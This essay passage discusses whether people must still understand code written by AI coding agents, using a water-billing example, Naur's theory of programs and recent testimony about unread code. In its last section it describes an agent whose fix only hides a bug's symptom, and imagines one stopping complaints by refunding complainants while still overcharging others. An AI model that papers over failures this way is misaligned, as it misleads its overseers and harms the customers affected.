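# Whether humans must still understand the software that AI systems write

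## What it means to understand a program, and who has stopped reading the code

Software begins as source code, text in a programming language that people can read and edit. A program called a compiler translates it into machine code, the long sequences of numeric instructions that a processor can run. Hardly any programmers read the machine code, but until recently somebody had always read the source code, if only because somebody had typed it.

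A coding agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can write, run, test and change code by itself. Coding agents now write most of the new code at several leading AI companies, and some of the people responsible for that code deploy it without reading it. Unread code is code that no human has read before it is deployed.

Whether it is reckless to leave code unread depends on what the reading was for, since software teams have other ways of catching mistakes. They can write a specification, which states what a program must do precisely enough that the program can be checked against it, and tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right ones. They can also require code review, in which someone other than the author examines a change before the team accepts it. Unlike testing, review by a human also means that someone besides the author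 knows the change. If the author is a coding agent, the reviewer may be the only human who does.

### Four kinds of understanding

"Understanding a program" can mean at least four things, and a person can have any one of them without the others.

- Line-level understanding is knowing what each statement of the program does.
- Design understanding is knowing how the parts fit together, why they are so, and how one could change the program safely.
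- Behavioural understanding is knowing what the program does from outside, including how it fails, without knowing its workings.
- Purpose understanding is knowing what the software is for and what would count as a wrong result.

Take a water company whose billing software contains this small function, written in the language Python:

```
def late_fee(amount_owed, days_late):
    if days_late <= 5:
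        return 0
    return min(amount_owed * 0.02, 25)
```

A customer who is up to five days late pays no fee. After that, the fee is 2% of the amount owed, up to $25.

Someone with only line-level understanding could work out that the function allows the amount owed to be negative. A customer who has overpaid by $200 would get a fee of minus $4, so the company would be paying her. The same reader could not tell whether 2% is the right rate, or what happens to the fee after the function returns it.

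Suppose the main billing program calls the function every month and adds the fee to the amount owed. Next month's 2% then applies to a sum that includes this month's fee, so the company charges fees on fees. Seeing the problem requires design understanding, because each part looks fine by itself. Design understanding also includes knowing that the five-day grace period is written separately into the reminder letters, which would be wrong if somebody raised the limit to ten only in the function. But if a coding agent changed `<=` to `<` overnight, a person who knew only the design would probably miss it, because the parts would still fit together.

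A clerk who has watched the bills go out for years would catch that slip the next morning, because customers who paid on the fifth day never used to be charged a fee. Her understanding is behavioural. She can report that something changed, but she can't explain why or say what the program would do in a case that has never come up.

Now suppose the contract grants five *working* days, but the program counts calendar days. The statements do what they appear to do, the parts fit together, and the bills look as they always have. Only somebody who knows the contract can tell that they are wrong. A billing manager who understands only the program's purpose would recognise the error from the first customer complaint, but she could not find its cause in the code. Tests might not help her either, because they would all pass if the person who wrote them also believed that weekends count.

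*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that AI companies hold audits in which the people responsible for a piece of work must explain it unaided to an independent auditor. The grading scheme scores design and implementation separately. A team passes on design if it can answer questions about the architecture, the decisions behind it and how the components interact. To pass on implementation, it must explain how the software should behave, including edge cases and failures, why it works, and how the delivered software differs from the specification. The implementation standard mixes line-level and behavioural understanding, and its wording does not require anyone to have read every line. In one of the paper's two invented cases, a team answers the architecture questions well but fails on a follow-up.

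### Naur's account of a program as a theory

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur made the best-known argument that understanding of a program's design exists in people and not in files. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he held that the main product of programming is the knowledge programmers build up, and that the program text and its documentation are secondary. He called this knowledge a theory, in a sense he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A person who has the theory of an activity can do it well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

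His main example is a compiler that one group of programmers, A, had written and that worked very well. Group B wanted to build on it to make a compiler for a modestly extended version of the same language on a different computer. Under a contract, B received the annotated program text, extensive written discussion of the design, and the right to ask A for advice. B drafted its extensions and sent them to A for review. In several major cases, A found that B had not used facilities that the existing structure offered and the documentation discussed at length. B had instead added patches that would have destroyed the compiler's power and simplicity. Members of A saw this instantly and could suggest simple solutions within the existing structure. About ten years later, after other programmers had taken over B's compiler without guidance from A, the original structure was still visible, but many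 shapeless additions had made it ineffective.

Naur's other case is a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production. The programmers who diagnosed its faults had worked with it full time since the design stage. They relied on what they knew and on the annotated program text, and could not think of any further documentation that would have helped. Programmers at the customers' sites, who had the documentation and full guidance, regularly ran into difficulties that the diagnosing team easily resolved.

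Naur concluded from such cases that a programmer who holds the theory can do three things that go beyond the documents. She can explain what each part of the program corresponds to in the world, and which parts of the world the program leaves out. She can justify why each part is as it is. When someone asks for a change, she can see which existing facility it resembles, and so where it belongs. If the water company wanted a discount for early payment, she would know whether the billing program could treat it as a late fee with the sign reversed or needed something new. In the terms above, Naur's theory is design understanding together with its connection to purpose, and knowing what each statement does is a small part of it.

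The ability to fit a change into a program's design matters most for software that has to last. Naur pointed out that a programmer can usually make a given change in many ways that all produce correct behavior. Some extend the design naturally and others are patches stuck onto it, and only someone with the theory of the program can tell which is which. So a program can pass all its tests while becoming steadily harder to change.

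Naur described this as the life and death of programs. A program is alive while a team that holds its theory controls the changes to it, and it dies when that team breaks up. A dead program can go on running and producing useful results, but nobody can respond intelligently when asked to change it. Naur called it "strictly impossible" for a new team to rebuild the theory from the documentation alone, although he later described such a revival as merely costly and likely to produce a theory that doesn't quite match the text. He thought the new team would usually do better to discard the old text and solve the problem from scratch.

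Naur's evidence is limited to two anecdotes, from his own experience or that of people he had talked to, and group B did get its compiler. Some of his philosophy is also dated. He thought that the theory was "inextricably bound to human beings" because it rests on recognising similarities that nobody can reduce to rules, like those between faces or tunes. Computers now recognise faces, and no one wrote down the criteria for them. His argument still supports the claim that programmers can't put everything they know into documents, but it gives much less support to the claim that only a human could come to know it. A coding agent that starts each task with only the files is roughly in the position of group B with nobody in group A to ask, and how well agents do in that position needs to be measured.

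### From vibe coding to unread production code

In February 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding". A month later the programmer Simon Willison described it as prompting a model to write code, accepting all the changes, and feeding it more prompts and error messages to see what it can build. Willison (2025), in *Will the future of software development run on vibes?*, liked this for experiments and prototypes but called it a terrible idea for production software, which other people depend on. He argued that most software engineering consists of changing existing systems, where the quality and understandability of the code are crucial, and that developers should be confident they know how and why the code they put their names to works.

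Willison also had what he called a golden rule, which Lemmer-Webber (2026) quotes in full in *Faulty Towers, vibe sickness, and the vibe bobsled*. He would not commit code (add it to a project's permanent record) unless he could explain to somebody else exactly what it does. If he had reviewed and tested the code and could explain it, he considered it ordinary software development, even if a model had written it.

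Fourteen months later, in May 2026, Willison reported in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like* (2026) that he had drifted from the rule. As coding agents had become more reliable, he wrote, "I’m not reviewing every line of code that they write anymore", including production code. His example is a routine component that runs a database query and returns the results. He knows that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, will get it right and will add tests and documentation if he asks, so he does not read the code, though he feels guilty about that.

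He defends this by comparing it with how large companies work. When another team hands over a service for resizing images, an engineer reads the documentation, tries it on some images and starts building on it. She looks at its source code only if something goes wrong. Willison has begun to treat agents the same way, but he sees that the comparison fails because Claude Code, unlike the other team, has no professional reputation to lose. He also worries about what safety engineers call the normalisation of deviance, in which people get used to skipping a precaution because nothing bad has happened yet.

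He has fairly clearly given up line-level understanding of routine components, and relies instead on tests and his 25 years of experience. He has also lost some of the signs by which programmers used to judge each other's work. In half an hour he can now produce a project with a hundred commits, a beautiful introduction and comprehensive tests, and he cannot tell by looking whether it is as good as one that somebody laboured over, even when it is his own. He cares more that somebody has used the software every day for a couple of weeks, which means he is asking for behavioural understanding.

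Lemmer-Webber, a programmer who is much more hostile to generative AI, thinks the drift was predictable. She argues that the slow parts of programming were always reviewing code and building a theory of it, not writing it. An engineer who does both for everything an agent writes loses the speed that was the reason for using the agent, so at each stage people find a reason to check a little less.

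She adds that people are worse at review than they think, and describes an experiment from Ka-Ping Yee's dissertation on voting-machine software. Yee and David Wagner planted three bugs in about 100 lines of code and told the reviewers which lines to search, but not how many bugs there were. Four reviewers spent about 20 hours in total. One, who knew the programming language very well, found the easy and medium bugs within about 70 minutes. The others found only the easy one, after two to four hours. Nobody found the hard one. This was a harder test than ordinary review, because Yee and Wagner had picked bugs that an insider could use to rig an election. It doesn't establish Lemmer-Webber's conclusion that reviewing the output of AI models is hopeless, but it does show that a skilled person can read a hundred lines for hours and still not have line-level understanding of them.

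Other programmers changed their habits earlier than Willison. In *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (2026), Willison dates the turning point to November 2025. *November Inflection* (2026), an essay on the software engineer Martin Fowler's website, singles out Anthropic's release of the model Opus 4.5 that month. The essay's author had programmed for almost four decades and wrote his last lines of code by hand in late 2025. By February 2026, the developer Manton Reece had seen several colleagues announce that they no longer read what their agents wrote. In *Read the code*, he quotes Peter Steinberger, who watches the code stream past and sometimes looks at key parts but admits that “most code I don’t read”. Another developer, Steve Troughton-Smith, told readers to think of agents as the new compilers. Reece himself reads everything. He says skimming takes him hardly any time, and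 he doubts that he could keep improving an app without its basic architecture in his head.

### How much of the code AI writes

The companies' own figures have climbed quickly.

- Google put the share of its new code that AI generates at 75% in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Google's engineers still have to approve it.
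- OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a figure of 80% in a 2026 interview that Bodkin and colleagues cite.
- Anthropic reported that Claude, its AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. For September the figure was more than 90% of contributions, as Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports from the company's filing for a stock-market listing.
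- The Russian technology company Yandex says that it created 90% of its new lines of code in November 2026 with the help of AI, according to Sostav's *96% инженеров «Яндекса» используют ИИ при написании кода* (2026).

These numbers measure different things, and "with the help of" could mean many levels of involvement. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that Anthropic's filing leaves "contribution" undefined, so it could mean a line or a whole set of changes, and does not disclose how much of the code reaches users without human edits. No outside party has verified the company's internal metrics, and the figure advertises a coding agent that Anthropic sells. Shares elsewhere were lower, at least in 2025, when 1,149 professionals surveyed by the software company Sonar estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their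 code on average. AI's share is clearly rising, though. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* (2026) reports that agents started more than 40% of pull requests (proposals to change a project's code) on GitHub, the largest host of source code, in September 2026, up from 17% in March.

None of this shows how much code goes unread. An engineer can read every line a model writes, and Anthropic says in its filing that its engineers spend more of their time directing and reviewing. But it also reports that the daily volume of code per engineer is more than 45 times the 2024 level. If an engineer spent ten minutes a day rereading her code in 2024, rereading it at the same pace would now take seven and a half hours. Bodkin and colleagues reviewed the measurements that Anthropic and OpenAI publish on their automation of research and found none that addresses whether staff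 understand the work.

The available evidence is testimony. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI for almost five years, was an early developer of Lean, a tool for machine-checked mathematical proofs, so he takes correctness seriously. In his *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026), he warned that people whose research the models drive are becoming less able, and less willing, to take "true ownership" of it. He then admitted, in a line Bodkin and colleagues quote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also quote an OpenAI researcher who posts under the name roon. He says staff have no real choice but to ask a second copy of Astra, the company's newest model, to read what the first has produced, whereas people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

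In July 2026, Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who created Claude Code, published a series of steps in AI adoption and placed the company on step 3, "pushing toward 4". Bodkin and colleagues summarize step 3 as automated development in which people step in only for exceptions. On step 4, Claude itself starts most of the agents.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made a weaker claim, though he is often quoted as saying much the same thing. He told MIT Technology Review that "nobody really edits code all the time anymore", as Hvylya's *Nobody really edits code anymore* reports, but someone who stops editing code can still read it. He also said he would not let a model "take the reins and design the whole thing", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*.

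These few people work at the companies that build the agents, and they are probably not typical. IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026) reports on a 2026 survey of 28,945 developers by JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, in which 58% said they have to spend more time reviewing what AI produces and 46% felt less ownership of their code. So most programmers have probably not stopped reading. Those who have include some of the people best placed to see what the newest models can do. This may be a sign of where the profession is going, or that enthusiasts take more risks.

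### Three grades of capability

How much human understanding AI could replace depends on how capable the AI is, and people who argue about this often have different systems in mind. Expert-level coding is the ability to do a given programming task about as well as a skilled professional, while a person still chooses the task and judges the result. An automated coder is an AI system that can do all the coding work of an AI company's engineers, including dull work such as maintaining old systems and changing software that somebody else designed. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, of which programming is a small fraction.

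At the water company, a system with expert-level coding could write the late-fee function from a clear request. An automated coder could maintain the whole billing system for years, through every tariff change. A superintelligence might also read the contract and the relevant law and judge better than the billing manager what the fee should be.

The companies' own milestones are hard to place on this scale. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It is unclear from the definition of the intern whether such a system could take charge of a large codebase and keep it in good condition.

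Some people argue that human understanding of software is becoming unnecessary, just as reading machine code became unnecessary once programmers could trust their compilers. Others argue that people could do without that understanding only if AI were superintelligent, and that their continuing need for it shows how far AI still is from superintelligence.

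## The argument that human understanding becomes unnecessary

In a talk at QCon London, a conference for software developers, Phillip Mortimer argued that AI makes all code "write-only", a programmers' term for code so dense that nobody, except possibly the person who wrote it, can understand or change it. According to InfoQ (2026), he proposed that teams stop relying on people to read code. Tests would define and document what the software does. Teams would rewrite faulty code instead of debugging it, AI would review code, and agents would monitor the running system and repair it.

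At least four independent arguments lead to a conclusion like Mortimer's. Someone who rejects the comparison with compilers, for instance, can still think that an AI author will always be available to fix its own work. The arguments also differ in how much human understanding would become unnecessary if they were correct.

### English as the next programming language

Programmers stopped reading machine code because compilers proved reliable, after extensive testing and in a few cases mathematical proof. Nobody now calls a programmer negligent for not reading her program's machine code. Giving it up also let programmers write longer programs and think in terms closer to the problem they were solving. On this view, a coding agent is another compiler, which translates English into Python, and people who insist on reading the Python will soon find the habit outdated.

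The trouble is that a compiler starts from a language in which every statement has a defined meaning, and English isn't one. Suppose the water company wants to warn customers about leaks. It asks a coding agent to flag every household whose average daily use over the past week exceeds 500 gallons. Either of these functions does that:

```
def possible_leak(daily_gallons):
    return mean(daily_gallons) > 500

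def possible_leak(daily_gallons):
    return median(daily_gallons) > 500
```

The mean is the week's total divided by seven, and the median is the middle value when the daily amounts are sorted by size. The two functions agree when a household uses roughly the same amount every day, so both would pass a test based on such a household. But if a family uses 290, 295, 300, 300, 305 and 310 gallons on six days and 2,400 on the seventh, its mean is 600 and its median is 300, so only the first function flags it. The company wants the warning if a pipe burst on the seventh day, but probably not if the family was filling a pool. Even a better programmer couldn't tell from the English request which function to write, because both are fair readings of it.

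A compiler never has to make that choice. Given the first function, it produces machine code that computes the mean, and if it produced anything else, the language definition would show that the compiler was wrong. So a programmer knows from the source code what the machine code must do and doesn't need to look at it. But she can't tell from the English sentence which of the two functions the agent wrote, so she has to read the function, try it on an odd week, or ask.

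Critics of the compiler comparison often point to the randomness of language models' output. In *I still care about the code* (2025), Birgitta Böckeler of the software consultancy Thoughtworks called language models "inferrers" rather than compilers, because their output isn't repeatable and predictable like a compiler's. *No, LLM is not going to replace software engineers, here's why* (2026) likens a vague request to rolling a die. If someone asks only for a login page, many different pages would fit, and the model picks one partly by chance.

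Randomness seems to me the lesser problem, if only because engineers could remove it without removing the ambiguity. A model that always wrote the same function for the same request might annoy pool owners every time. And once an agent has written a function, that function behaves as predictably as any other. Randomness matters more if teams treat code as disposable, as Mortimer recommends, because any rewrite could swap the mean for the median without anyone noticing, unless somebody had written a test for the week with the pool.

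The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1979) argued against programming in English in *On the foolishness of “natural language programming”* (EWD 667). People who wanted to instruct computers in their native languages assumed that formal notation made programming hard, and that if the machine did more of the work, the human would have less to do. Dijkstra replied that the total amount of work isn't fixed, because communicating across an interface is itself work, and a badly chosen interface can increase the burden on both sides.

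He also thought that formal notation makes thinking easier, because its few simple rules exclude nonsense that people can hardly avoid in ordinary language. He wrote that what people call the naturalness of their native tongues is mostly the ease of "making statements the nonsense of which is not obvious". He believed that Greek mathematics got stuck because it stayed verbal and pictorial, and that symbols now let schoolchildren do what once took a genius.

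Steve Krouse updated the argument for coding agents in March 2026. According to daily.dev's summary of his essay *Reports of code's death are greatly exaggerated*, a specification in English seems exact until the software grows, and then it proves imprecise. His example is a text editor that several people can use at once. People know roughly what that means, but it is much harder to state what should happen when one person deletes a paragraph while another is correcting a word in it. Krouse concludes that good code is valuable in itself because it contains well-made abstractions, and he expects people to use even human-level AI to build better ones.

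Defenders of natural language have two replies. The first is that it works. Conffab's *Reports of code's death are greatly exaggerated* (2026), a response to Krouse, is by a software engineer who has spent decades watching promises to replace programming languages fail. Until late 2025 the writer would largely have agreed that specifying a system meticulously enough is programming it. Now, the writer says, "reasonably imprecise descriptions" produce something very close to the intended system, however baffling that is in theory. This is probably true of software that resembles a lot of existing software, since the agent can fill the gaps with what most people would want. But people usually judge how close the result is by trying it, and in an ordinary week both versions of the leak warning would appear to work.

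*On the success of 'natural language programming'* (Brooker, 2025) gives the better reply. Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services who works on AI agents, accepts that natural language is ambiguous but points out that almost all programs have started from it. Customers say vaguely what they want, and programmers fill in some of the gaps with common sense and ask about others, such as whether a "daily average" should be the mean or the median. Brooker argues that people have always arrived at specifications through corrections like these, whereas critics count every correction as a failure because they imagine that somebody has to get from a messy request to a perfect program in a single step. The computer can now take part in the conversation, and whatever it settles with the customer carries over, so the water company would have to explain only once what it means by an average.

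Brooker concedes that this is easy for programs whose results don't matter much, but that with other programs it may not be obvious that the current answer is wrong. In those cases he would sometimes go back to a formal language. He is also interested in systems that restate a request in precise terms, look for inconsistencies and generate test cases, so that the customer can check whether the system has interpreted her request correctly. He quotes a description of one such system, built by his colleagues, that compares this checking to code review.

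I think Brooker meets the objection about ambiguity, but the process he defends is no longer much like using a compiler, because people who use compilers don't have to answer questions about what they meant. In Brooker's loop, someone must know whether the mean or the median is right, and either the agent must ask or the person must notice an odd result. People therefore still need to understand the software's purpose and some of its behaviour, but they don't need to understand routine code line by line.

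The comparison with compilers gives programmers no reason to stop understanding their software's design. When they stopped reading machine code, they still knew the design because they were writing the source code that contained it. Programmers who also stop reading source code will know the design only if they have worked it out in the specification or in conversation with the agent.

### Unread software from other people

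Most people who depend on software, including the water company's billing manager and her bank's customers, have never read any of it. Programmers also build on libraries (ready-made code that other people publish) without reading them, and nobody blames the engineer in Willison's comparison for using another team's image service the same way. If she can depend on code that other people wrote, it isn't clear why she should have to read code that an agent wrote for her.

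Willison himself raised the usual objection, that people are accountable and have reputations to protect. Alex Ewerlöf, a software engineer and early user of AI coding tools, takes it further in *Coding is NOT solved* (2026). He points out that nobody can fine or imprison an AI system, and that the worst anyone can do is unplug it. He treats AI as a tool whose results a human has to answer for. He argues that nobody can be responsible for what they don't understand, so that human has to understand the code.

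One can reply that a reputation is useful mainly because it predicts good work, and a track record does that too. Willison says that Claude Code keeps doing straightforward tasks well. He also suggests that a large company should want a customer management system only if at least two other giant enterprises have used it successfully for six months. Most code from an agent falls short of that standard. The agent may have a long record, but a program it wrote this morning for one water company has no other users and has not been in service for months. A new version of the model may also behave differently from the one people learned to trust.

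Another reply is that a company can be accountable even if its tools can't. Willison quotes the political commentator Matthew Yglesias, who tried vibe coding for five months and decided that he would rather have professionally managed companies use AI to make better software and sell it to him. A customer of such a company has somebody to sue, even if nobody there has read the code. I find this fairly convincing, and it suggests that Ewerlöf is too quick to conclude that accountability requires understanding. Chief executives answer for plenty of code they have never seen, but they can normally do so because somebody below them understands it. The threat of a lawsuit gives a company a reason to look for faults but doesn't help it find them.

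The comparison with suppliers does not hold for unread code, because there may be nobody who has line-level or design understanding of it. When the image service fails, the engineer who uses it can call the team that built it, and somebody there will know how it works. Delegation spreads understanding among people, so the user of a piece of software can do without those two kinds if she knows what the software should do and how it behaves.

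### Calling the author back

But perhaps the other party doesn't have to be a person. Human authors forget what they wrote, change jobs and retire, so programmers put a lot of effort into comments and tidy structure for whoever comes next. The AI system that wrote a program is available at any hour, can reread the whole program in minutes, and can explain it as simply or as technically as anyone likes. Naur thought that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. If a company can consult the AI system at any time, the team never has to break up, and human readers matter much less.

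The obvious objection is that the AI may not be able to explain or repair the software. A company that calls the agent back gets the same model or, more likely, a newer one, and that model may have to reconstruct the reasons for the design from files and notes because it has no other memory of the earlier work. Its explanation can be fluent but wrong, and someone who has never read the code will struggle to tell. If the agent fails to repair a fault, the company's staff must learn the system from scratch, probably while customers are waiting.

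Defenders can fairly answer that human maintainers fail as well. Naur's group B had expert advice and still proposed patches that would have ruined the compiler's design. An agent only has to do better than the people the company could actually hire, and when a repair goes wrong, the company can often go back to the last version that worked. A second model can check the first one's explanations. Each new generation of models should also find the old code easier to work with, an improvement the company can't expect from each new generation of employees. The argument depends on whether present systems can maintain a large program in this way, which has to be measured.

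If AI-written software were good enough, people could give up much of their understanding of it. In the comparisons with compilers and suppliers, some human still understands the design, whereas a reliable AI maintainer would take over both the code and the design.

The agent would still have to find out that something was wrong. Monitoring software can easily detect a crash or a sudden jump in refunds. It would not detect the late-fee program's mistake about working days, because the program's behaviour has not changed. The agent could repair that fault in seconds once somebody who knew the contract had pointed it out.

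### Code that nobody could read anyway

A more radical argument compares AI coding to board games. The strongest Go and chess programs at first imitated human play. Later programs learned by playing millions of games against themselves and began to make moves that grandmasters struggle to explain. Today's models write readable code because they learned from code that people wrote for each other. As developers increasingly train them to write code that works and runs fast, the models may lose the human habits of clear naming and orderly structure, which this training doesn't reward.

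Programs would then resemble natural objects. People could test them from the outside and, at great expense, study how they work inside. Requiring that humans understand the code would mean settling for worse code, just as a Go program would play worse if it could only make moves its opponents could follow.

Even if the prediction is right, people might still need to read the code and be unable to. Companies could also train models to write readable code, or ask them for it, and accept some loss of speed.

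There is little sign of the drift so far. In *Code readability assessment and improvement*, Dantas and Maia compared code from language models with developers' solutions and found that the models' code often had fewer readability problems. They also report that models, combined with tools that scan code for common defects, were effective at making code more readable. This counts against Mortimer's claim that AI-written code is too dense to read. It isn't evidence about design understanding, because a program made entirely of tidy functions can still be hard to follow as a whole. But so much code goes unread at AI companies seemingly because there is too much of it, not because it has become obscure.

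Some people are deliberately trying to move away from code that humans can read. Slashdot's *Will AI Force Source Code to Evolve* describes experiments with programming languages that minimise tokens, the small chunks of text that a model processes, without concern for human developers. It also quotes Stephen Cass, an editor at the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, who asked whether AI could go straight from a request to the intermediate code that compilers work with, so that nobody would need languages like Python. Cass acknowledged that this has obvious downsides. Neither the experiments nor his question shows that models are moving away from readable code by themselves.

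Success is also often harder to measure in code than in Go, which weakens the comparison. The rules of Go determine who has won, so a program can learn by playing against itself. No such rule determines whether a leak warning is good, so somebody has to write a test, and the model learns to satisfy that test. The comparison works best where success is easy to measure, such as making a sorting routine run faster.

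Programmers go on changing code for years, whereas a move in Go is finished once the player has made it. In *Comments and byte-compiled Lojban*, Lemmer-Webber (2015) asked whether computers that could truly program themselves would still need comments and variable names. She thought they would need these, or at least something like them, because working out the purpose of the code again every time takes a lot of work. Agents that maintain their own code therefore have some use for clarity, though it may not be the same clarity that people need. Programmers avoid copying a piece of code into forty places because they will forget some of the copies when they change it, but the duplication might not be a problem for an agent that could reliably find all forty.

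If AI did surpass people at programming as far as it has at the game of Go, line-level understanding would become impossible for people, and design understanding probably would too. Behavioural understanding would matter more than ever, because people would learn what a program does mainly by testing it from outside.

### How much reading to give up

Most people who write about this want to read some of the code but not all of it. Böckeler suggests imagining that you are on call, responsible for responding if the software fails at night, and asking at what point you would be comfortable deploying a change of 1,000 or 5,000 lines. She observes that most teams are nervous even about letting a bot install routine library updates without human review. At a minimum, she would want to stay on top of the test code herself.

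Beyond that, she weighs how bad a failure would be, how likely it is, and how likely she is to catch it. She insists most on caring about the code where a failure would do great damage and be hard to detect. She wrote this in July 2025, and the models released that November and afterwards have presumably made many failures less likely. But a wrong bill is still just as harmful, and it isn't clear that the newer models have made one easier to notice, since there is now much more code to search for the cause.

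The programmer who blogs as ezyang (2026) suggests a different division of labour, in which people read less code and direct the model more. He argues that anyone who treats an AI model's output as code to read has already lost, since there were never enough reviewers even for code that humans wrote. He would rather be a very difficult customer, who makes the model justify whatever doesn't make sense and redo whatever isn't built the way he wants. This approach gives up much of the line-by-line understanding but tries hard to ensure that a person still understands the design. It also makes better use of the model's constant availability than repairs alone, because people learn something from its answers.

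Addy Osmani used to advise programmers to review every line that AI generated. In *The Code Nobody Reads*, Osmani (2026) argues instead that every change needs *some* review, which another agent may do, and a person who owns the decision to release it. He predicts that line-by-line reading will become the exception in every industry, as each one finds other grounds for trusting its software. Because a model doesn't reliably give the same answer twice, nobody can certify it the way they certified older code generators, so the trust has to come from the checks around it. Osmani notes that he isn't neutral, since he helps build a tool that writes code.

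According to Osmani, the speed of the change depends on how hard it is to check work that nobody has read and to undo failures that the checks miss. A company can restore yesterday's version of a web page in minutes, but it can't undo a dose of radiation that a machine has already given to a patient.

He also warns against thinking of code review as a search for bugs. Microsoft researchers asked developers in 2013 why they reviewed code, and the most common answer was to find defects. But when the researchers classified 570 review comments, only 14% were about defects. In the rest, developers taught each other, shared context, proposed better approaches and maintained the team's norms. Much of this passes design understanding from one person to another, and an automated reviewer that found every bug would not replace it.

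The weak point in his position is that the owner of a change may not understand it. Osmani describes a post, seen by more than eight million people, by an engineer two weeks into a job at a big company who spends the day pressing enter on code that nobody reads. That engineer may well be the official owner of every one of those changes. Osmani takes the post to show what happens when a company gives up reading code before it has built anything to replace that reading. It also shows that requiring an owner achieves very little unless the owner knows enough to reject a change. The owner would have to know at least what the change is for, how it could fail and how to reverse it, and would need some grasp of the design if the change touches several parts of a system.

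Ewerlöf, who published his essay two days before Osmani's, sounds like his opponent. He lists only four kinds of software that people don't strictly have to read:

- personal software
- proofs of concept, which show that an idea can work
- throwaway automation, where the budget only allows for checking the results
- AI that someone deliberately uses as a weapon

A mistake does little harm in the first three, and in the last the attacker aims the harm at somebody else, though Ewerlöf would want tight controls even there. He says most of the software that companies pay engineers to build falls outside the list, and he names healthcare, finance, aviation and power plants among the fields where somebody has to be accountable.

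But Ewerlöf also treats the need for human understanding as a matter of degree. The time people spend on understanding the code should depend on how many customers a failure would reach, whether it would spread to other systems, whether something would contain it, and how soon anybody would notice. Böckeler and Osmani could accept all of these criteria. Ewerlöf and Osmani disagree about how much software will be safe enough to need little human understanding. Osmani thinks that better checks will eventually make most code that safe, in every industry. Ewerlöf thinks that the AI will inevitably fail at some point, and that somebody who understands the system will then have to fix it.

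Neither of them suggests that people could stop knowing what the software is for, and none of the four arguments supports that idea. Somebody at the water company has to decide whether a family filling its pool should get a leak warning. An agent that had read the contracts and ten years of complaints might well decide better than the billing manager. But the company would then be trusting the agent to judge what customers need, which takes much more trust than letting it write Python.

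## The argument that doing without it would take superintelligence

The opposing argument is that people could trust only a superintelligence with everything they now use their understanding of software for. In steps, it is:

1. People use their understanding of software to do certain jobs, such as working out why it failed.
2. If people are going to depend on the software, somebody or something has to do all of these jobs.
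3. An AI system can replace human understanding only if it does every one of them at least as well as people do.
4. A system that could do so would be superintelligent.
5. So while people still have to understand code, AI is not superintelligent.

This argument is a reconstruction, because the programmers who come closest to making it don't go as far as step 4. Chris Lattner, who created the compiler system LLVM and the programming language Swift, probably comes closest. In a conversation reported in *Build to Last* (Howard, 2025), he objected to "people that are making decisions as though AGI or ASI were here tomorrow". AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, and ASI is superintelligence. Lattner seems to think that a team could stop caring about its program's architecture only if AGI or ASI had arrived, but he doesn't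 say which of the two it would take.

Others talk only about current models, or give advice that doesn't depend on how capable the AI is. In March, Willison (2026) quoted the developer David Abram, who says language models don't understand the system they work on and don't know why a decision is right or wrong. Sridhar Vembu, founder of the software company Zoho, tells his engineers to use AI "but never cede our understanding to AI", according to Singharia, in *Zoho Sridhar Vembu warns engineers over AI coding*.

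The programmer who blogs as Ayende sets the highest standard for models, writing in *Maintainability in the age of coding agents* that "you cannot trust a model to act with absolute competence". If you tell a model to make an application secure, he expects it to agree and then put a secret key where users can find it. But no engineer has absolute competence either, and companies manage to run software that engineers wrote.

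Step 5 also doesn't follow from the other four. They imply that people will need to understand the software until superintelligence arrives, but not that the need would end then. The argument needs that as a further premise.

### Five jobs and the capability they take

Whether step 4 is right depends on what the jobs are. The grades in this table are rough judgements, not measurements.

| Job | Least capable system that could take it over |
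|---|---|
| Noticing that a request was wrong | One with expert-level coding that also knows the customer's business about as well as a good employee |
| Diagnosing an unfamiliar failure | An automated coder |
| Judging a change to the design | An automated coder that has the reasons for earlier decisions |
| Knowing when to stop | An automated coder that can tell when its own work is likely to be wrong |
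| Answering for the result | No level of capability is enough by itself |

People often fail to notice that a request is unclear. In *Software Engineering is dead (again)*, the programmer who blogs as fffej recalls asking a colleague to put a case study on the web. The colleague published fffej's email as a downloadable file. A person or a model could have avoided this by asking one question, which takes good habits more than great intelligence.

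The water company's late fees are a harder case, because the request was clear and only someone who knew that the contract meant working days could see the mistake. Even an automated coder might not know that. But the billing manager does, so knowing it doesn't take superintelligence.

Diagnosis is harder to hand over, because a bad repair can look like a good one. Lattner described a senior engineer who gave a bug report to an agent and let it run. Its proposed fix made the symptom go away, but Lattner called it completely wrong. It would have replaced one bug with several that were harder to understand, and put a lot of code in the wrong place. At the water company, an agent might respond to complaints about fees on fees by refunding everyone who complained. That would stop the complaints, but the program would keep overcharging everyone else.

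Expert-level coding is enough to diagnose a failure if the symptoms point clearly to the cause. If the failure is unfamiliar, somebody has to work out how the whole system fits together, often while it is down. The programmers who diagnosed faults in Naur's monitoring system could do that because they had worked on the system for years. Diagnosing unfamiliar failures is part of an engineering team's work, so it calls for an automated coder, a system that could do all of that work.

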